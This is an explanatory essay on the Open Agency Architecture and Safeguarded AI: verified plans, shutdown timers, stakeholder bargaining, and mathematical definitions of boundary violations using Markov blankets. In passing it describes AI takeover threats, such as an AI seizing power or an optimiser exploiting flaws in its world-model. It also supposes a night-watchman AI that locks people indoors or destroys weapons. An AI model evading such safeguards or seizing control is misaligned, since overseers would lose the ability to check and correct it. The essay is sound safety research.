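# Boundary constraints and stakeholder bargaining in the Open Agency Architecture

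## What is the Open Agency Architecture, and where do its goals come from?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for getting useful work out of AI systems that would be unsafe to run without restrictions. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, published it in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Powerful AI systems search for a plan inside a formal model of the world that people have reviewed. Software then checks a proof that the plan stays within set limits, and a body of stakeholders decides whether to carry out the plan. By the time Dalrymple stopped using the name in 2024, the idea had grown into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

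Some goals of a system built on the Open Agency Architecture are prohibitions, above all on violating boundaries, the interfaces that separate the inside of a person, group or institution from the outside. The rest come from bargaining between stakeholders who want different things. The early texts leave much unspecified about how the prohibitions and the bargained goals fit together.

### The problem it answers

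In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Dalrymple asked how best to build an AI system that helps people end the acute risk period ethically, without adding catastrophic risks worse than the ones they already face. The acute risk period is the time during which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. His examples include a small group using AI to take over the world, an AI system seizing power for itself, and AI systems acquiring nearly all the means of production through a long series of purchases that each look innocent.

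In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of bounded jobs such as supplying clean water, and using the time gained to work on the harder and more familiar problem of building an AI that shares human values, "including all that is good and beautiful". Given how little time he expected there to be, he thought the harder problem was probably not on the critical path. *Safety First*, a post about Dalrymple's plans, describes the hope that safety requires only the absence of actively harmful outcomes, which should be easier to secure than everything people want. In the comments under his 2022 post, Dalrymple called the OAA a compromise and accepted that it bypasses the central problem if that problem is building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever.

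Powerful people must also be willing to adopt such a strategy. In *AI Neorealism*, Dalrymple asked whether the strategy would be a Pareto improvement for a coalition big enough to implement it, roughly a weighted majority of the people whose decisions about AI matter strategically. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. His August 2023 list goes further and includes an ethical obligation to come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, a far larger group than those decision-makers.

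### From Drexler's model to Safeguarded AI

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explainer that Dalrymple proofread, traces the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas to Eric Drexler's open agency model. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals, plans out of sight and then acts. He proposed dividing the work into separate roles. Generative models produce many plans on request, most of which are discarded. Independent critics help people choose among the plans. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, and others monitor the results. This division prevents a planner with a bad plan from approving or executing it. Drexler stressed that a model of any ability could fill any of these roles.

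Drexler made the fairly modest claim that this arrangement should make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. Dalrymple kept the separation of roles but wanted much stronger assurance when somebody accepts a plan, so he turned to mathematical proof.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, recast the sketch as a research programme with nearer targets. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that works out the consequences of letting another AI system act and keeps that system within agreed limits. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, and the candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple kept the larger ambition as a longer-term goal, hoping to persuade the world that such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years and earn enough in the meantime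 to justify the wait. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

Also in 2024, Dalrymple and other researchers named the wider family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts: a world-model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world-model. All of these approaches need a specification from somewhere, but the OAA is unusual in making the negotiations that produce it part of the design.

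"Guarantee" also has a looser meaning in this literature than the word suggests. Dalrymple first wanted proven upper bounds on the probability of harm, then widened the programme to accept estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided they include an adversarial search for the worst case.

### The basic terms

In grid balancing, for example, the world-model would be a set of equations linking weather, demand and the load on each power line. A trajectory is one complete course of events in that model, including the AI's actions. One example is a January week in which a storm arrives on Tuesday and the controller starts the reserve plant at six. A policy, or plan in everyday language, is a rule for acting on what has happened so far, such as "if any line passes 90 per cent of its capacity, start the reserve plant". In Kolly and Segerie's formal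 scheme, a policy takes in the whole history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single one out. For example, engineers may know only that a transformer has between a 1 and a 3 per cent chance of failing in a heatwave. A guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set. So if a plan leads to a blackout whenever the transformer fails, it cannot meet a 2 per cent limit on blackouts, even if the engineers' best guess for the chance of failure is 1.5 per cent.

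Dalrymple relies on credal sets because a proof about a model doesn't cover the places where the model is wrong, and a strong optimiser may well find those places. (He usually writes "infra-Bayesian", after a theory of learning and decision that works with such sets.) The set needs enough distributions that one of them should expose a harmful plan, but not so many that some member always predicts disaster and every plan fails. One commenter on the 2022 post remarked that the proposal relies heavily on this technique and that, if it is sound, there ought to be a toy example of it. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that one should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

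### The pipeline

In the process described in the 2022 post, an agenda-setting system first helps people's representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are up for negotiation. AI services that Dalrymple calls modellers then write the world-model from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers try to find mistakes in the current model by looking for trajectories that it permits but that would astonish a human reader, since these often indicate an error. A version-control system records each change, who has approved it, and where stakeholders have agreed to disagree.

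Elicitors help stakeholders express what they want, and what they want to prevent, in the formal language of the world-model. Kolly and Segerie's examples are that the AI should not raise anyone's probability of dying or physically hurt anyone. As with modelling, some services test the draft, in this case by searching for trajectories that satisfy every preference written down so far but that people would hate. Preferences have their own version-control system because a preference that refers to parts of an old world-model needs rewriting when the model changes.

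The next step is to search for policies using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which runs inside the world-model and produces policies that do well under various weightings of the stated preferences. A verified simulator constructs ways in which the current policy could go wrong. AI heuristics speed up the simulator's search, but Dalrymple chose a kind of algorithm in which a bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make the answer false. The same principle applies to the final check, which must produce a certificate, a machine-checkable argument that the policy meets its specification within the world-model. In Dalrymple's later formulation, a typical certificate shows that if some condition holds at one time, the probability of some other condition at a later time lies within a stated range.

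A bargaining solver then calculates how much each stakeholder values each policy and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. If the choice involves a lottery, the random numbers come from a public source that anyone can verify. The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by a weighted majority vote, or by some other procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

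The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates concrete tasks to narrow, short-lived policies. All of these policies have time limits. Kolly and Segerie describe one way to enforce a limit, a reward that turns negative if the system has not shut itself down by the deadline. Dalrymple calls this a shutdown timer and prefers it to a shutdown button because it gives people a regular chance to change course.

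It is unclear how long the timer should run. In the 2022 post, Dalrymple suggested that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy some number of decades. Four months later, Kolly and Segerie mentioned a week, and perhaps a minute for the narrow policies. The difference matters a great deal for safety. By their account, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

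### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple rested the plan on four assumptions:

1. Scientific Sufficiency: it is feasible to train a world-model that people fully understand and that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period.
2. Deontic Sufficiency: some humanly understandable set of features of trajectories exists such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety very probable, and accessible technology can keep them there.
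3. Model-Checking Feasibility: AI-assisted proof methods can, soon enough to matter, establish high-confidence bounds on how a trained policy performs against the world-model and the safety requirements.
4. Time-Bounded Optimization: developers can put time limits on training so that capable systems do not lock in their effects beyond the limit.

"Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. The second hypothesis introduces boundaries. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy for it: a person who understands nothing about music can still be sure that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. A footnote in the 2022 post narrows the claim for an initial period after deployment, while the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. During that period, only the effect of the system's own actions on the features would count, not harms that would have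 happened anyway.

Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the model-checking hypothesis, since nothing is released from containment without a proof, but harder to accept for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. A proof that a plan respects a list of prohibitions can be valid even if the list is inadequate, and checking the proof would not expose the gap. Only the elicitors' hostile searches and the reviewers' judgement guard against this mistake.

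### Two sources of goals

In the 2022 post, stakeholders supply all the desiderata through the elicitors, both prohibitions and ambitions, and the solver compares policies "with varying tradeoffs between desiderata". The walkthrough has no step at which anyone exempts some desiderata from these tradeoffs, so it does not quite describe a bargain within fixed prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie are more explicit, and their account, read literally, implies that the boundaries themselves are negotiable. They write that most of the desiderata would be negative constraints that Dalrymple proposed to represent as boundary violations, and that a few would describe the task. They add that the desiderata will usually conflict, so a bargain is necessary.

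Dalrymple developed the boundary constraints and the bargaining rule largely in separate places. The 2022 post mentions boundaries only as a reason for optimism about the second hypothesis. In another post that month, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he named them as a tool for specifying a core safety property to check policies against. The bargaining rule came later. The 2022 solver only has to find a Pareto-optimal policy, and there are usually many. The August 2023 list includes both ideas but doesn't connect them. Under problem 9, plans must verifiably satisfy safety criteria that include not violating the natural boundaries of humans. Problem 13 involves searching for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains.

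As problem 9 is worded, a plan that breaks a boundary is rejected before any bargaining starts, however much the other parties would gain from it. Kolly and Segerie's wording instead implies that the person behind that boundary is one more party with something to trade.

Even particular goals are not classified consistently. The August 2023 list includes clean water among the bounded jobs for the AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, Dalrymple agreed that the safety specification would probably have to cover clean water separately, because boundaries alone would not cover it.

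By 2024, stakeholders had a formal role in both parts. Dalrymple's programme thesis includes a strand of work called "sociotechnical integration", which would develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, along with bargaining solutions and the final decision to deploy. His reason for including it was that a recipe for AI that reliably obeys any specification is dangerous if the people it affects had too little say in the specification. The thesis's sample specification, which does not mention boundaries, caps the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

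## What is a boundary, and how could a violation be written as a formula?

Any list of the injuries an AI system must not cause will probably omit some that a capable planner could find. Dalrymple hoped to replace most of that list with one measurable property, which is whether the outside world affects the inside of a person only through the usual channels. The mathematics for this begins with the Markov blanket.

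### Markov blankets

Suppose rain makes a pavement wet, and a wet pavement makes people slip. Someone who hears that it rained should expect more slips. But someone who already knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipping from hearing that it rained, provided rain causes slips only by wetting the pavement. Statisticians call slipping and rain conditionally independent given the state of the pavement.

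A Markov blanket plays the part of the pavement for whole groups of variables. If Z is everything inside and S everything outside, a set of variables B is a blanket when

p(S, Z | B) = p(S | B) × p(Z | B).

Anyone who knows B completely cannot improve a guess about the inside by looking outside, or the reverse. Judea Pearl introduced the idea to pick out all the variables that bear on a guess about some chosen "internal" ones, according to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025). In a network of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because knowing an effect can make one of its causes informative about another. For example, if either a burglar or a cat can set off an alarm, and the alarm is ringing, then finding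 the cat beside the sensor makes a burglar less likely, even though neither affects the other.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) applies Markov blankets to people. Light reaches the brain through the eyes, and thoughts reach other people through words and actions, so a person's skin, senses and actions together form something like a blanket. The post defines a boundary violation as infiltration, meaning influence from the environment that gets inside without passing through the blanket. It acknowledges that real blankets leak; airborne viruses, for example, affect people in ways they can't control.

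### Critch's directed version

The post simplifies a definition by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, models the world as a series of complete states, one for each tick of a clock, where each state depends only on the one before. He divides every state into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

- **V**, the interior, which he calls the viscera: a person's organs and thoughts.
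- **A**, the active boundary: features that the interior mostly controls, such as a moving hand.
- **P**, the passive boundary: features that the environment mostly controls, such as the light on the retina.
- **E**, the environment: everything else.

The blanket is "directed" because it has separate channels for outward and inward influence. These channels cannot always be cleanly separated. In a handshake, for example, both people control each hand.

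With a perfect boundary, the environment at one tick has no direct effect on the interior or the active boundary at the next. Critch measures departures from this with conditional mutual information, I(X ; Y | Z), the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. His two formulas are

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ).

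Here φ is a probability distribution over entire histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number. Critch leaves Agg open and suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. Infiltration is how much the environment reveals about a person's next internal state and next action, beyond what their present state and senses reveal. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction, and includes mind-reading. A definition of violation that uses only infiltration would therefore let an AI system read someone's thoughts, as long as it changed nothing inside them.

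Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. He describes those decisions with a rule that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. If such a rule describes the system perfectly at every time step, infiltration is zero. So infiltration also measures how far a person's behaviour is outside the control of their own state and senses.

These quantities are defined using only information and causation, not anyone's preferences. Critch conjectured that this would make it easier for parties with very different preferences to agree on respecting boundaries than on most other norms. He called this speculation, though he suspected there was a theorem behind it.

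### A one-bit example

Shrink the interior to a single bit, which normally comes from a fresh fair coin toss at every tick, and let the environment be another fair coin. With probability q, the outside bit overwrites the inside one. The two bits then match if an overwrite happens (probability q) or if the inside coin happens to agree anyway (probability (1 − q)/2). Together that makes (1 + q)/2, and the leak per tick is

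1 − H((1 + q)/2) bits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

This assumes that an overwritten bit looks like any other. If the overwrite leaves a trace in the interior, such as a wound in a body, then an observer gets one full bit in a fraction q of cases, so the leak is q.

| Chance of an overwrite, q | Leak without a trace (bits) | Leak with a trace (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
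| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000007 | 0.001 |

Without a trace, the leak is about 0.72 q² for small q, so making an intrusion ten times rarer reduces the leak by a factor of about a hundred.

Suppose that at each tick, one kind of overwrite kills a person with probability 0.001, and a draught nudges their pulse with probability 0.1. The draught leaks about 10,000 times as much as the killing, or 100 times as much if both leave traces. A small infiltration score therefore can't show that a person is safe. Any limit strict enough to forbid the killing would also forbid the draught.

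Taking the maximum leak across ticks instead of the average helps in some cases. If a lethal overwrite is certain to happen at exactly one tick in a thousand, the average leak is 0.001 bits, still below the draught's 0.007. The maximum is 1 bit, which correctly ranks the overwrite above the draught. But the maximum doesn't help when the overwrite has a small chance of happening at every tick.

Mutual information also fails at the other extreme, when the harm is certain. It depends on variation, and if a plan releases poison in every possible history, the presence of poison never varies. Observing the poison then provides no information, so the measured infiltration is zero. A usable formula has to compare what the plan does with what would have happened otherwise.

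### From a leak to a violation score

The safety check needs a violation score for each trajectory, 0 when a boundary is intact and negative when something violates it. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes an August 2022 tweet in which Dalrymple used this sign convention. He imagined a "night watchman" AI whose utility would be the lowest score of any citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. Taking the minimum means that extra security for a million people cannot make up for a violation of one. But once one citizen has a score of −20, milder violations of everybody else do not lower the AI's utility. A hard constraint avoids that problem because it rejects the plan if anyone's score is too low.

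Negating Infil gives a number in the right range, (−∞, 0], but that number describes a distribution of trajectories rather than a single one. A later definition by Dalrymple is closer to what the check needs. In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he wrote that boundaries divide an abstract causal model, not physical space. To "pierce" a boundary is to make that model predict worse than the best model that has the same parts but allows influence to cross between them.

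One way to write this down uses two models. Let r be the ordinary model, which predicts a person's next state and action from their own state and senses, and let m be the model that also takes the environment into account. With small letters for what actually happens on a trajectory τ, the score is

s(τ) = − maxₜ max{ 0, log₂ [ m(vₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | vₜ, aₜ, pₜ, eₜ) / r(vₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | vₜ, aₜ, pₜ) ] }.

If both models fit φ exactly, the average of the logarithm at a given tick is Critch's conditional mutual information for that tick. On a single trajectory, the logarithm works much better. Suppose the ordinary model gives a healthy person a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the next tick, while m, which includes a bullet in flight, makes death nearly certain. The ratio is about a million, so the score is about −20. In the one-bit example without a trace, the draught cannot score below −0.14, because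 the ratio is at most 0.55/0.5. The plan that always poisons people also scores badly, provided that engineers fit r to ordinary life and not to the plan's results.

The score measures surprise rather than harm. A stray signal that makes a pacemaker skip one beat might be as improbable as one that stops it, and would then score just as low. Since every real boundary leaks a little, hardly any trajectory would score exactly 0, so somebody has to decide how far below 0 a score must fall to count as a violation.

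Whether something counts as a violation also depends on what the ordinary model contains. Dalrymple's answers to a list of test cases illustrate this. Speech that distracts someone probably does not pierce their boundary, because the model already includes hearing, but a sound loud enough to cause damage does. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably does too, because the model represents people as able to walk to the next street. If that person was already a prisoner, though, more concrete would add no further prediction error. Infectious disease raises a similar difficulty. One commenter asked how to distinguish a cell that lets in a virus from one that takes in nutrients without appealing to the cell's preferences. A model fit to ordinary winters will already include people catching flu, so it may not count an infection as a violation.

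*A list of core AI safety problems* adds two requirements. A score has to cover the whole trajectory, including actions, because otherwise a good outcome could justify any way of reaching it. For example, a plan that locks everyone indoors for a week and then lets them out might leave the final state looking fine. Dalrymple also wanted any performance measure to have both an upper and a lower limit, or to be a plain yes or no. A score that can fall without limit breaks that rule, but it is easy to fix by setting a minimum or recording only whether the score fell below a threshold.

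### Clocks, scales and unfinished mathematics

Critch knew that his single clock left out relativity and quantum mechanics, but did not think this made the concept useless. Dalrymple called the global discrete clock "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* and preferred a partial order, which records only which events causally precede others. He thought that might be enough for his purposes. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher working on boundaries, wanted to remove time from the definition. Dalrymple expected this to make boundaries even harder to define, but said he wouldn't be shocked if it turned out to be necessary.

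Even where relativity doesn't matter, the formula's result depends on the length of a clock tick. With ticks of one second, somebody can clap and startle a person nearby before the next tick. There was no sound at the passive boundary at the earlier tick, so the formula counts ordinary hearing as infiltration. With ticks of a microsecond, a bullet spends several ticks in the skin before it reaches an organ, so the state of the skin accounts for everything the bullet does next, and the formula gives zero infiltration. Beck and Ramstead make the general point that where each element interacts only with its neighbours, every element has a blanket at every moment, whatever the system is doing. This is a good reason for Dalrymple to put boundaries in an abstract model, where "skin with a bullet in it" need not be one of the ordinary states.

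Markov blankets are also hard to apply to things that move. If the variables describe small regions of space, a grasshopper's blanket changes completely when it jumps. The researcher Abram Demski once argued on similar grounds that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets, but later withdrew the claim. One commenter under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* still considered blankets the right building block, because they are defined by statistical independence, not fixed places, but had no full answer to the problem of movement.

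Boundaries exist at several scales. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple wanted the AI to respect them at various levels of the world-model. Boundaries at different levels can conflict. An immune system, for example, protects the body by destroying some of its cells. The mathematics also does not settle where a person ends. According to *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, blanket criteria imply that a mind's boundary is nested, spans several scales and sometimes includes objects in the environment. A safety specification would therefore have to state whether damaging someone's notebook counts as damaging their mind.

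By Dalrymple's own account, the mathematics was incomplete in February 2024. He considered Critch's fuller idea of boundary protocols, rules that would let a boundary open by consent, strictly better than his own version, but did not see how to fill in the details. A workshop that April made less progress than he might have hoped. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's account, describes a small group going slowly through one talk and finding that each person was translating its symbols into a different mathematical framework. They were still negotiating the meanings of "system" and "dynamics", when the writer wanted to be negotiating the meaning of "boundary violation". The group proposed precise definitions of a system and its interface, but not yet of time or of a part of a system.

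Some critics doubt that more work will fix this. One commenter under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argued that any precise definition will either leave easy ways to hurt someone without piercing their boundary, or cover so much that people pierce one another's boundaries all the time. In the second case, whether an act is acceptable would depend entirely on implied consent, not on the boundary. Another commenter fairly replied that this was asserted without proof. The argument is still a useful test for any proposed formula, and the bullet and clap examples show that Critch's version can be too narrow or too broad, depending on the length of the tick.

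### Institutions

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces Critch's examples of boundaries, which extend well beyond bodies to a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups and a national border. Critch warns that not every constraint or social norm counts as a boundary.

That warning is hard to follow for institutions. A firewall separates causes by blocking traffic, but the line between two companies' money may be only two entries in one bank's ledger, which are separate because courts and banks treat them that way. A new law can move that line without any physical change. A company's employees are also members of families and citizens of states, so its interior overlaps with many others. Where two governments claim the same valley, measuring information flow may show who controls it now, but not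 whose border an AI system should respect.

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, miyazono raised the point that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on culture, law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several possible boundaries. Miyazono saw an advantage in this, because developers could build systems around the boundaries that the law already protects, which would make an open agency architecture easier to deploy. But the constraint would then inherit whatever is unjust or disputed in that law. Stakeholders would also have to agree on institutional boundaries before the constraint could protect anyone.

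Even bodily boundaries involve choices of this kind. Miyazono asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. Another question was how much of a toxin one person may give another, with exhaled carbon dioxide, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol as the test cases. A violation score helps somewhat with toxins. Breathing near someone fits the ordinary model and filling a sealed room with carbon dioxide does not, but people still have to set the threshold in between. The score can't determine whether a fetus has a boundary, because the formula starts from a list of whose boundaries count. Miyazono guessed that boundaries that emerge without such choices might be enough for preserving life, and that preferences matter mainly in corner cases like these.

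### Finding blankets in data

Someone has to locate a boundary in the world-model before a formula can score it. Dalrymple's main plan was to have people help build the model and perhaps mark the boundaries afterwards as a layer of interpretation. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests automating the search through causal discovery, which infers from data which variables influence others. The post's author asked a member of a causality research group whether this could find agents in the real world, and remembered the answer as roughly "yeah possibly".

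Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that looks for blankets directly. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and the number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the size of the system. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element cannot pass from the object to the environment without first belonging to the boundary. Because many labellings satisfy these rules, the algorithm favours those that give the simplest description of the whole system. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings.

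Beck and Ramstead tried the method on four simulations. On a burning fuse, it usually labelled the moving flame as the object, though some runs picked out the burnt section behind the flame. Those runs scored worse on the statistical measure used to choose between solutions. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that switches between two patterns of motion, the method labelled one pattern the object, the other the environment, and the transition between them the boundary.

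The result for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, is more awkward for anyone who wants to protect boundaries. In the most common solution, the moving balls were the object and the still ones were the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly around each collision. In the next most common, the still balls were the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both are reasonable ways for a physicist to describe the toy, but a rule against crossing the object's boundary would forbid different things under each.

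Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects in the simulated cell, and it used five, including separate ones for the nucleus and the membrane. But the algorithm gave the membrane a new object label when it developed rotating, flagella-like structures, and eight particles inside the cell kept switching between labels. A system guarding the object with the original membrane label might therefore register its disappearance, although nothing had attacked the cell.

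The algorithm can identify patterns that make a simulation easier to describe, including moving ones. It doesn't distinguish which patterns are people or which ones matter, and Beck and Ramstead deny that its labels have any metaphysical significance. They also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction. It models motion as linear and treats any deviation as noise, and its labels soon become uninformative without fresh observations. This is a serious limitation for the OAA, which has to check where people's boundaries will be under a plan that nobody has carried out yet.

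## Does keeping every boundary intact keep people safe?

Even if engineers could locate everyone's boundary and score it correctly under any plan, the Open Agency Architecture would still need it to be true that humanity survives if all those boundaries stay intact. Dalrymple hoped boundaries would mostly support what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, though by 2024 he accepted that they could not fully support it.

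### What the hypothesis claims

In his 2022 post, Dalrymple conjectured that people can find understandable features of finite trajectories that make existential safety highly probable when all of them are near 0, and that technology can very probably keep them there. Each feature takes a value between minus infinity and 0, so violation scores are natural candidates. He thought it plausible that a suitable property, Q, lies strictly between two extremes:

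all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each arrow means that anything satisfying the left side also satisfies the right. Q therefore demands less than ideal morality but more than leaving someone alive. An AI that killed all but a dozen people and kept the survivors in a bunker would satisfy "don't kill everyone", but presumably not Q.

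If Q forbids every boundary crossing, the left-hand arrow looks false. A commenter under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by the standards of most people and countries. If ideal principles agree, following them sometimes means crossing a boundary. The AI would therefore have to forgo some good actions, but the plan's safety depends on the right-hand arrow. The commenter also doubted that arrow, and thought that no finite list of prohibitions could ensure existential safety.

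The best argument for the hypothesis is the analogy with hearing. The 80-decibel limit works because sound damages hearing through one channel, a meter can measure what passes through it, and the limit leaves some margin. Nobody needs to know whether the noise comes from an orchestra or a drill. Boundaries appeal for a similar reason. A bullet, a nerve gas and a weapon nobody has invented yet must all get inside a body to kill it directly, but a list of banned weapons would omit the last one.

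Chris Lakin, who compiled Dalrymple's remarks on boundaries, distinguished violating a boundary from destroying it in *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024). Injecting someone with harmless saline violates their boundary, while injecting a deadly poison dissolves it. Stealing from a house and burning it down differ in the same way. Lakin argued that preventing dissolution matters more for safety, so a constraint that allows a few minor violations might still keep people alive.

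Keeping every boundary intact would not prevent every harm, just as a limit on noise protects only people's hearing. A speech at 60 decibels is too quiet to damage anyone's hearing but can still start a riot, and people can starve without any noise at all. How serious the gaps in boundaries are depends partly on whose violations the AI has to prevent.

### Refraining from violations or preventing them

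Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes side constraints from a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint limits what an agent may do, whatever its goal. A utilitarianism of rights makes it the goal to minimise the total amount of rights violations, including those by other people. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. A utilitarianism of rights permits the authorities to punish him, but a side constraint against punishing the innocent does not. Nozick favoured side constraints because he thought people are ends in themselves and nobody may use them merely as means.

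Dalrymple has treated protecting boundaries both as a side constraint on the AI and as a goal for it. His requirement that plans must not violate people's natural boundaries is a side constraint. But in a January 2023 comment, he described his favourite target for an AI system as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which sounds like a goal. He also imagined a "night watchman", a single dominant AI whose sole goal, after the acute risk period, would be to guarantee its citizens a baseline level of security. Everyone could then have an AI of their own, because the night watchman would stop them from going to war. He acknowledged that a failure of the night watchman could be fatal.

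Dalrymple has said that the name derives from Nozick, whose night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force. But Nozick's state must respect side constraints, while Dalrymple's AI maximises the score of its worst-off citizen. Suppose a murder scores −20 and a week locked indoors scores −10. If the AI can prevent one certain murder only by locking a million people indoors for a week, it will do so, because that raises the lowest score from −20 to −10.

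The AI would also be indifferent between one murder and a million, whereas under a utilitarianism of rights the number of victims would at least matter. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that moral theories in which numbers do not matter cannot explain why human extinction is worse than a single death.

Lakin disagreed with having an AI minimise violations. When the Hitler example came up, Lakin wondered whether the theory might need something like this, but disliked how close it came to utilitarianism. This objection is more reluctance than argument, though the locked-down city example does provide an argument.

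It's possible to protect people without accepting that tradeoff. In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), Lakin uses the example of a cat stabbed by a sword. This requires that there is a sword, that it meets the cat, and that the cat is too weak to resist it. A protector could intervene at any of these points, and some interventions, such as giving the cat armour, do not cross anybody else's boundary. An AI could therefore have the goal of preventing violations but be limited to permitted means.

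In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) independently proposed something similar. His night watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would keep the peace between countries and leave one-off murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if Russia persisted, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman assumes that developers already know how to align such a system, so he does not claim to solve the specification problem. He also accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan as a condition of agreeing to the plan. The protected borders would then depend partly on which countries had the power to refuse.

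Dalrymple's rule for the initial building period, that only the AI's own counterfactual impact counts, makes sense, since no new system could prevent every assault in the world in its first week, and no plan could keep all the features at 0 if it had to. One way to write the rule for each person i is

impactᵢ = min{ 0, sᵢ(with the plan) − sᵢ(if the AI does nothing) },

where sᵢ is that person's violation score. The calculation has to be separate for each person. If engineers used a worldwide total instead, an AI that killed one person to save five would register an improvement, and the rule would have become a utilitarianism of rights.

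Even the separate calculation misses some harms. If a gunman is certain to shoot someone at noon, an AI that kills that person at 11:55 barely changes the victim's score. Dalrymple's treatment of the prisoner has the same implication, since extra concrete adds no violation.

The rule also weakens the link between boundaries and existential safety. An AI that does nothing scores a perfect 0, even if a rogue AI elsewhere kills everyone. Under this rule, safety therefore depends on the AI also having a protective task, which would have to come from the bargain between stakeholders. If the AI must prevent violations by anyone, a score near 0 is much better evidence that people are safe, but achieving it would require an AI powerful enough to police the world.

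### Cancer, food and the automated economy

According to the explainer by Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple thought the OAA probably could not be used to ensure that people don't die of cancer. Cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket, and intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary. He thought it could protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because cancer does not threaten humanity's survival. But it does show that "safe" here means little more than that humanity survives. The line between inside and outside is also less clear than the examples suggest, since asbestos and some viruses cause cancer from outside. Ensuring that nobody dies in a pandemic also requires the AI to prevent harm that it did not cause. If it only has to refrain from violating boundaries, it could withhold a vaccine.

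Dalrymple accepted that implication in January 2024, in his replies to a list of test cases under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He wrote that withholding a cure from a dying person was "definitely not" a violation, because failing to do something beneficial is not a counterfactual impact. Another commenter asked whether this would still be true if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. Withholding the cure would still not be a violation under the counterfactual rule, because the patient dies whether the AI withholds the cure or does nothing.

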